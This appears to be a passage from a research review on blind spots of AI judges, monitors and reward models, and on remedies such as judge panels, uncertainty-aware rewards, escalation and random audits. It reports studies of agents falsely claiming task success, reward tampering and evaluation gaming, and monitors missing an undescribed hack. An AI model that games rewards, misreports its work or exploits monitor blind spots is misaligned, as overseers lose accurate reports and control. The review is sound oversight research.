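A missing document can make a fault undetectable, however capable the judge is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

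Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho isolated this cause by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, so guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but price made almost no difference to the scores.

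Without the source, judges sometimes became stricter rather than more lenient. On news summaries, a judge that could not see the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. The difference was 13 percentage points without the article and 53 with it. Training on the verdicts given without the article would penalise good and bad sentences almost equally, so it would do little to correct errors, even though the judge gave definite verdicts.

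The number of errors a judge misses without the source is less certain, because it depends on how a program matches the judge's complaints to the errors people marked. On answers based on retrieved passages, the share of errors the judge found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it under a generous matching rule. Under a rule based on overlap with quoted text, the share fell from 95% to 92%.

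Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their answers using a judge's reports. On an instruction-following test, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge could not see the task. It reached 87% when the model was told to revise without a report. The experiment revised single answers and did not update the model's weights, but it shows that uninformed criticism can be worse than none. Missing context caused the failures throughout, and the comparisons scored the judges' verdicts, not their confidence.

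### Confident claims of success

Sometimes the evidence is available and the judge is misled by something else. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task but the system's records show it has not. An airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Of 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, 616 were false successes.

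Advani asked five judges whether the agent had completed its task, using several prompts. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 when it read the whole conversation and 0.632 when it also had the full task specification, so missing instructions explain little of its difficulty. Removing the agent's last message raised its score to 0.640, the best result of all. Three of the judges also rated conversations with confident claims 27 to 36 points more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. The test set was small, so differences of a few hundredths between prompts could be due to chance, but the low scores were consistent.

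A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, so the transcripts did contain usable evidence. Advani also reports that people reviewing the most suspicious 10% of conversations would find 13% of false successes with the best judge and 72% with the classifier. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set and only 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the conversations. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so it is the better comparison.

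False success was common and easy to describe, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain why the judges missed it. They apparently treated a confident tone as evidence of success. Familiarity mattered for the classifier, whose AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. The judges also stated their confidence, which Advani used to rank conversations but did not test for calibration.

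### Errors planted in long reports

Research agents search for sources and write long reports, which gives judges a lot to read. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in an agent's reasoning, its use of tools or its final report. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. Each judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

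The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of report errors. Results varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of structural errors in tool use, but 37% of cases where tool use was poorly grounded in evidence. There were only 11 structural errors.

A tie counts as a miss, so these figures do not mean that judges preferred the faulty version about half the time. Qwen3-32B missed all 140 reasoning errors. It is very unlikely to have preferred the faulty version every time, so it must have given most pairs the same score. In training, a tie has the same effect as a label of exactly 50%. The conjecture predicts this weak signal at the second link, but here it came from a small fault in a long text.

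When judges scored individual steps instead of the whole process, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the length of the material. Missing categories also made final reports harder to judge. When Gemini scored reports in small sections, a rubric raised its success rate from 23.2% to 56.9%. The rubric made almost no difference for either model on reasoning errors scored step by step.

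*Time to REFLECT* does not measure confidence. Its results support difficulty and missing categories as causes of the errors, but they don't rule out unfamiliarity, because the paper doesn't sort the errors by how familiar they were.

### "Unfamiliar" successes on mobile phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) do name unfamiliarity as a cause, but use the word differently. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, they collected 931 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on Android phones. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, judges were wrong on 9% to 24% of attempts.

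To find the causes, the researchers examined attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. There were 48 of these with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict, rejecting 30 successes and accepting 18 failures. Qwen was too lenient, accepting 71 failures and rejecting 7 successes.

The researchers attribute nine of GPT-5-mini's errors and four of Qwen's to an "unfamiliar success state". In one, the task was to start chatting in a messaging app, and the agent opened a new conversation. The benchmark counted this as success, but the judges required a sent message. Few people would call a new message screen unfamiliar. The benchmark and the judges applied different criteria for success, which is closer to a gap in the rubric. In these errors, the judges also rejected good attempts, so the errors are not missed failures.

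Qwen missed failures for more ordinary reasons. In 27 cases it accepted partly finished work, and in another 27 it overlooked a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park. In the other 17 it accepted the work because the final screen looked right. GPT-5-mini's most common mistake, in 12 cases, was relying too heavily on the last screenshot when an earlier one showed that the agent had succeeded.

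Stated confidence did not help find these failures. The researchers' own simpler judge also rated its confidence as high, medium or low. With every model they tried, it chose high for 95% to 100% of its verdicts and never chose low. Even the best version was wrong about 9% of the time, so it must have made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

Wang and colleagues then used this simpler judge to train a phone agent by reinforcement learning, so the study is also relevant to the third and fourth links. The table compares three models, each used as the judge, with a program that checks the phone's state. Precision and recall are calculated for successes, so low precision means the judge rewarded many failures.

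| Source of reward | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. The program had an advantage because its checks also measured the final success rate. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen rewarded more failures and produced a slightly worse agent. The researchers treat the difference between these two agents as only suggestive, and it vanished when they compared the agents' final versions on the full set of tasks. They did not track which failures the judges rewarded, so the experiment cannot show whether those failures became more common.

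### Safety classifiers across datasets

Researchers have better confidence data for safety classifiers, or guard models, than for most judges, because they can read the classifiers' probabilities directly. In 2024 tests, Liu and colleagues found that a guard model's calibration could vary greatly between datasets. The table gives four models' lowest and highest calibration errors across seven sets of user requests.

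| Guard model | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 9.0% (OpenAI Moderation) | 68.1% (HarmBench) |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 7.6% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.4% (Aegis) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 8.0% (WildGuardMix) | 50.5% (HarmBench) |
| WildGuard | 4.4% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.8% (OpenAI Moderation) |

Familiarity alone may not explain these differences, because two of the models had lower errors on some test sets that their developers hadn't built. WildGuard's error was 19.7% on its developers' test set and lower on four of the other six. Aegis-Guard-Defensive's error was 16.4% on its developers' test set and 8.0% on WildGuard's. The datasets also differ in difficulty and in what they count as unsafe. A model can be confidently "wrong" because its developers and the dataset's developers defined "unsafe" differently, a mismatch similar to that of the phone judges that required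 a sent message.

Newer models still make confident errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested recent guard models on benchmarks they had kept out of their own model's training data. The average calibration error was 8.75% for their model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate alternatives. They also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which is a more useful measure here than average calibration. Qwen3Guard gave clearly more of these than their model.

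One cause may be that a familiar phrase makes the model confident about a request it has misread. When Lek and colleagues revealed a request piece by piece, several models jumped to near-certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", even if the rest of the request made it harmless. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. These errors are false alarms, not missed failures, but they show that confidence can depend on a single feature of the text.

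### Reward hacking by type

The failures that matter most for training include reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined existing datasets of this behaviour and tested six models as detectors on 5,021 examples, some hacked and some honest. The table gives three detectors' accuracy on each type, counting both missed hacks and false alarms as errors.

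| Type of hack | What the model does | Examples | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Changes the code that computes its reward | 334 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Style gaming | Adds surface features that a grader counts | 2,261 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 66.2% |
| Evaluation gaming | Passes a check without a real solution | 1,976 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
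| Deception | Hides how it got a result | 407 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Environment exploitation | Alters the test setup, such as a time limit | 43 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 79.1% |

The two stronger detectors did worst on environment exploitation, the rarest type in this collection. But it may not have been rare in their training data, and 43 examples are too few for a firm ranking. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of honest examples, so its low accuracy partly reflects false alarms.

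Detection was worse in long records of agents using tools. For the four strongest detectors with complete results, the share of hacks found was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of these records than on the other datasets. The two groups of datasets also differed in record length, task, type of hack and how people had labelled the examples, so Quan and colleagues could not isolate a cause.

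Another experiment comes closer to testing how a judge handles unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks in five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each dataset in turn. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five datasets. On School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

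Fine-tuning also made the model much more confident in some of its errors on the unseen datasets. This shows up in the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of −log p when the model gives the correct answer a probability of p. The penalty is 0.92 for a wrong verdict held with 60% confidence and 4.6 for one held with 99% confidence. The average penalty rose from 0.55 to 1.37, even though the model had become better at ranking examples. Average calibration error didn't reveal the problem, since it fell slightly, from 21.3% to 19.2%. These confident errors are evidence against the first link of the conjecture, which predicts hedging, though a new dataset can contain types of hack that the model has already seen elsewhere.

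### A hack that no prompt described

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, left one type of hack out of all the monitors' prompts. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. The prompts described two ways to cheat: removing required orders from the list and marking orders complete without evidence. The omitted hack was to add orders that nobody had asked for and complete those, which raised the share without finishing the required work.

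Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all 10 scripted examples of the two described hacks. It flagged none of the first 5 examples of the undescribed one, and every suspicion score it gave them was 0.10 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. In Kezendirane's replication with 25 new examples, the model again flagged none, yet a keyword search found that 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders. Like the ordering agent's judge, it usually identified the behaviour but didn't count it as a fault.

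A missing category explains only some of this. One prompt limited the monitor to counting the two listed actions, so ignoring the third was correct. Another defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. That definition covers the new hack, but Gemini still flagged nothing. Apparently it did not infer that completing extra orders would raise the share. It ran with minimal thinking, so more reasoning might overcome this.

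A monitor that was unsure about the new hack would have scored it near 0.5. A score of 0.10 would attract no attention, and if it fed into a reward, the agent would be penalised little for the hack. The new failure would then be under-corrected, as the conjecture predicts, but because the monitor was confidently wrong rather than unsure. However, the scores are uncalibrated ratings, and all the examples came from one scripted agent doing one artificial task.

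A weaker monitor did better, though for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders. It seems to have reacted to a change in the list and mistaken an addition for a removal, which was one of the familiar hacks. When Kezendirane gave it extra evidence about each change, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

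The hacks in this experiment were scripted, and those that arise in training may look different. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study of code generation by Li, Zhou and colleagues, in which monitors trained on hacks that researchers had prompted often missed hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

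## Ways to restore the missing signal, and their limits

Hedged labels, confident errors, and faults that the judge notices but has nowhere to record each need a different repair. The table shows what six common remedies can do about each problem.

| Remedy | Hedged label | Confident error | Fault noticed but not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | Helps if the judges make different mistakes | Helps if the other judges are right | No help while all use the same rubric |
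| Penalty for uncertain rewards | Lowers the reward, for good and bad behaviour alike | No help | No help |
| Escalating doubtful cases | Helps if the next judge knows more | The case is never sent on | No help |
| Random human audit | Finds the failure at the rate it occurs | The same | The same |
| New rubric heading | Helps if the doubt came from a missing rule | Helps if the error came from a missing rule | Repairs it |
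| Retraining the reward model | Helps if the new labels are better | Helps if the new labels are better | Helps only after the rubric changes |

### Panels of judges

The simplest way to compensate for one judge's blind spot is to ask several judges and count their votes. Several uncertain verdicts can combine into a confident label, and a majority can outvote one judge that is confidently wrong. Both benefits depend on the judges making different mistakes.

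Suppose each of n judges' errors has variance v, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. With perfect correlation, they are worth one.

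Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

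The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the same judges made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they used the correct answers. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

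All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They voted unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them. On the other 29, a soft label made from the votes would assign 100% probability to a wrong answer.

Some of these errors may be differences in convention. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the judges answered "contradiction" too readily. The level of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main analysis, but the judges could share a reading of the instructions that explains more of it.

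A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The errors of these 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than each of them. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three model families with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

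### Shared errors in stronger models

Replacing weak judges with strong ones may make their errors more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Any two accurate models agree often, simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

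similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified case, two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

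Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

The same study trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models gained more when the two models' errors differed. This is evidence about the third link, from label to corrective signal. It suggests that a judge can be more useful when its blind spots differ from those of the model it trains, even if it is no more accurate overall.

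In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) later tested judges directly on pairs of responses. The first row of the table is for a bank of five small open models with two prompts each. The last row is for a bank that combines those five models with six frontier models, using one prompt each. The second benchmark covers safety.

| Judges | Error correlation, RewardBench | Effective votes | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
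|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open judges | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open one was only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak judges therefore added more independent information, although on RewardBench the three strongest judges still gave the best verdicts.

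A mixed panel may be most useful for finding cases to check, since its members disagree more often. But a correlation averaged over familiar questions can hide total agreement on a new type of failure. Hossain and colleagues showed that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority verdicts became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. Their selection method chose ordinary majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets.

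### Reward models that report uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number, which hides whether the score is a guess. An uncertainty-aware reward model also produces an uncertainty estimate u, and from it a range:

lower bound = r − k × u, upper bound = r + k × u

Here r is the predicted reward, and k sets the width of the range. In an ensemble, several reward models, or several small output networks on top of one shared model, score the same response. The average of the scores is r and their standard deviation is u. Suppose three members give one response scores of 7.1, 6.8 and 7.4, and another 8.9, 5.2 and 7.5. The averages are 7.1 and 7.2, but the standard deviations are 0.3 and about 1.9. With k = 1, the ranges overlap, so the second response's slightly higher average is no reason to prefer it.

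Another method uses less compute. It fits a single output layer and calculates how well the training data determined that layer's weights. Uncertainty is high when a response's internal representation varies in directions that the training comparisons rarely covered. This measures statistical distance, so a failure expressed in ordinary wording may get low uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such methods: two kinds of ensemble, the single-layer method, and one that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers at ETH Zurich used these methods to train reward models on three preference datasets, then tested the models on RewardBench. No method was consistently best. The size of the starting model, and whether it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, mattered more than the method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the developers attribute to greater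 overconfidence. They didn't use the reward models to train a policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better behaviour.

### What happens when training penalises uncertainty

A developer can use the uncertainty estimate to lower doubtful rewards before reinforcement learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules for doing so are versions of one formula:

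adjusted reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the ensemble's scores, and β is the same coefficient that sets the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting model. The result approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows and its lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β). Reversing the signs gives an optimistic rule, μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty.

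The table applies both rules to invented responses, with β = 1.

| Response | Mean score | Variance | Pessimistic reward | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good reply | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Known failure | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| New failure, members disagree | 7.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| New good behaviour, members disagree | 7.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| New failure, members agree | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

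The pessimistic rule scores the new failure below an ordinary good reply, which is what a developer wants. But it penalises the new good behaviour in the same way, because variance doesn't show whether an unfamiliar response is good or bad. A model trained under this rule would tend to keep to responses like those the reward model was trained on. The conservative reward model in the biographies experiment had the same drawback.

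The penalty also has to be large enough. In the earlier group, where three known failures scored 2 and a new one scored 5.5, the new failure would keep the only positive advantage unless the penalty exceeded 3.5 points. A smaller β gives a larger penalty, but at β = 0.1 the bell-curve formula would subtract 20 points from the disputed responses in the table. Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalised score can fall below the lowest score any ensemble member gave, which no interpretation of the ensemble's scores justifies.

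The optimistic rule would be dangerous if nobody checked the results, because it gives the disputed new failure the highest reward. It is useful for collecting data, because it leads the policy to produce more unfamiliar responses, which people can then label.

Neither rule helps when all the members agree on a wrong score. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that members of an ensemble can fail in the same ways. Members trained on the same judge's labels would all learn its consistent errors, and their agreement would look like certainty.

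Another approach gives uncertain rewards less influence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range and treat its width as noise. They then multiply each response's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

In one example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model scores a long, heavily formatted reply at 20 and a good short one at 8. Ordinary normalisation gives the long reply an advantage of +1.66 and the short one −0.15. Because the range around the long reply's score is wide, the new weighting reduces its advantage to almost zero.

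The same weighting also shrinks negative advantages. If the signal variance is 4 and a response's noise variance is 12, the multiplier is 0.25. A new failure that the reward model correctly scored three points below average would then receive an advantage of −0.375 instead of −1.5. The weighting is meant to make training safer, but in this case it produces the conjectured under-correction. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would instead lower the failure's reward.

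Pan and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates were better than those of competing methods at identifying which responses had been scored accurately. They left tests of reinforcement learning on language models to future work, and warned that the estimates may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the reward model's training data.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained policies with uncertain rewards discounted, which reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that a reward's error grows with its uncertainty. This is doubtful for AI judges because their accuracy often falls before their confidence does.

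### Escalating doubtful cases

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can pass uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person. Jung and colleagues' *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduced a version with a statistical guarantee. As Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, describe it, the developer sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect cases that people have labelled, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
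2. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagreed with people on cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible given that count.
4. Lower the threshold in steps, and keep the last one before this upper limit exceeds the target.

The judge then decides every new case in which its confidence is above the threshold and leaves the rest undecided. Suppose the developer will accept 10% disagreement and a 5% risk that the guarantee is wrong. If the judge agreed with people on all 29 labelled cases above some threshold, the developer can use that threshold. A judge that disagreed with people 10% of the time would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of agreeing on all 29, which is within the 5% limit.

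Jung and colleagues measure a judge's confidence by asking it the same question several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences in the prompt, and averaging the probabilities. They report that their system often agreed with people more than the strongest judge did alone, at lower cost.

The guarantee covers the average error rate over all accepted verdicts. A 10% target allows 100 errors in 1,000 accepted verdicts. If ten of the 1,000 concern a new failure type, the judge can get all ten wrong without breaking the guarantee.

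Jin and colleagues also examined the assumption that a judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. This did not always hold for GPT-4, so they trained a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them.

The assumption weakens further when the judge has to choose among many responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a higher threshold came with lower agreement, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5 72B choosing summaries, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. When the judge first made a shortlist and then chose from it, the figure stayed at 0.04 or below in both steps.

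### Confident errors that never reach the next judge

A confidence threshold cannot catch an error when the judge's confidence is above the threshold. Sending the case to another judge anyway may not help much, because the next judge often makes the same mistake.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without writing text. Three language models graded the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

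Escalating doubtful cases from a classifier to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight. More expensive language models also repeated the errors. Escalation mainly saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

Many of these "errors" were ratings that differed from people's by about one level on the scale. The judges tended to rate lower than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. The result may therefore overstate how often judges share a real misunderstanding. It still shows that using a stronger model can't make up for information that both judges lack.

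### When the data shift

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Reinforcement learning is meant to change what the policy writes, so it breaks this assumption. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a correction fitted to one policy can fail on another even on the same prompts, because the new policy's style or length may interact with the judge's biases.

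A rise in the failure rate can make a judge's approvals less reliable even if its ability to recognise bad responses hasn't changed. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 20% of the policy's responses are bad, 5% of those the judge passes are bad. If the policy gets worse and 50% of its responses are bad, that share rises to about 17%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrections based on how often a given verdict is right are sensitive to this kind of shift. Corrections based on how often the judge catches a bad response avoid the problem as long as that rate stays constant, but a new type of failure can change it.

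*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that such guarantees fail under shift unless developers verify them again. Its method monitors incoming cases for a shift, leaves some of them undecided, and keeps adapting the judge. *SCOPE* (2026), unrelated to the voting method of the same name, controls the error rate among accepted pairwise verdicts and cites evidence that judges' confidence is sensitive to shift.

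### Random audits

People can find failures that every judge misses by reading a random sample of outputs. If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that n random checks include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of outputs, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of including at least one case, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. A single case can look like an accident, and it takes about 6,300 checks to have a 95% chance of including at least three.

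These figures hold only if the reader recognises the failure. If readers miss half the cases, they need about twice as many checks. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, so 3,000 checks would cost at least $3,000. Checks that require reading a long agent transcript would each cost far more.

A developer can search more efficiently if something distinguishes the failures from other outputs. Suppose 100 outputs out of 100,000 contain a new failure, and people can check 1,000. The table shows how many failures they should expect to find. In the middle column, 80 of the 100 failures are among the 5,000 outputs the judge was least sure about, while in the last column none of them are.

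| How the developer chooses the 1,000 outputs | Judge hedges on most failures | Judge is confident about all of them |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | 1 | 1 |
| At random from the 5,000 least confident verdicts | 16 | 0 |
| Half by each method | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Auditing by confidence helps a lot if the judge is unsure about its mistakes, but it is useless if the judge is confidently wrong. Splitting the audit budget keeps about half the benefit and gives a 39% chance of catching at least one failure that the judge is sure about.

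Auditing by novelty would check the outputs furthest from the judge's or reward model's training data. This could find confident errors if they look unusual. If 80 of the failures were among the 5,000 most unusual outputs, the audit would again be expected to find 16. If the failures were unrelated to novelty, it would be expected to find 1, the same as a random audit, and fewer if they looked especially ordinary. The available measures of novelty, including the energy score that LeVine and colleagues tested, are also imprecise.

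Scarinci and colleagues combined guided and random checks. An expert reviewed all 1,416 labels that the panel disputed, plus a sample of 400 that it accepted. The judges had been divided on 300 of those 400 and unanimous on the other 100. The expert overturned 12, all from the 300 on which the judges had been divided. The panel's 267,246 verdicts cost $290.50, and people never looked at 86% of the products.

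Even when 100 checks find no errors, the error rate could be almost 3%. The judges were unanimous on about 36% of the products, so as many as 135 unanimous errors could have remained. Some of these could easily have come from a consistent misunderstanding of one rare attribute.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no statistical method of correcting a judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

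### New rubric headings

Adding a criterion to the rubric is often the easiest way to make the judge's grades reflect a known failure. Suppose the coffee agent's rubric adds up three scores out of ten. The reply that ignores the allergy gets 8 for intent, 9 for brand voice and 8 for personalisation. The reply that checks the cart first gets 8 for each, because the extra question interrupts the conversation. The unsafe reply scores 25 and the safe one 24, so training would favour the unsafe reply. If the rubric also scores safety, and the unsafe reply gets 0 and the safe one 10, the safe reply wins by 34 to 25.

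The judge's notes are a good source of new headings, once people have checked them for false alarms. The additional cost of grading is small. Rao and Callison-Burch report that even when each criterion needs a separate request, costs rise far less than the number of requests.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built an unusually broad rubric of 329 items from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into separate criteria, then reviewed the list several times for missing behaviours, overlaps and unclear rules. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on these items, so a developer can see what the reward favours and change it.

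This showed that their own reward favoured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The judge measured sycophancy by comparing each response with the model's answer to the same question with the user's opinion left out. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics absent from the training data. This is evidence for the second and third links, because correcting what the reward counted also changed the models' behaviour.

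The experiment also shows why a new heading may have little effect by itself. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights from rankings of sample responses, but many of the 329 behaviours rarely or never appeared in those responses, and the researchers used only 89 items, chosen mostly because the responses varied on them. This procedure would have almost no data for weighting a rare failure, so a developer would have to set the weight by hand. The models being trained also scored and ranked the responses, so they could have missed the same faults in both steps.

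A heading also has to be specific, since a broad definition of manipulation did not help Kezendirane's monitor.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs

When a reward model has replaced the judge during training, a new heading has no effect until the developer relabels some data and retrains the reward model. Retraining on the current policy's outputs also makes those outputs more familiar to the reward model, which helped in the biographies experiment.

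If the same judge labels fresh outputs by the same rubric, it will repeat its confident errors, and the reward model will learn them from more examples. Retraining helps with a new failure only if the labels draw on something new, such as a revised rubric, a human verdict or the result of a tool check.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a test for when a correction needs updating. People label some of the new policy's outputs, and the developer compares the results with what the corrected scores predicted. If the average difference is not close to zero, the developer recalibrates. For example, suppose the scores predict that 80% of responses are good, but people approve of only 70 out of 100. The difference of 10 percentage points is more than twice the standard error of about 4.6, so the old correction no longer fits.

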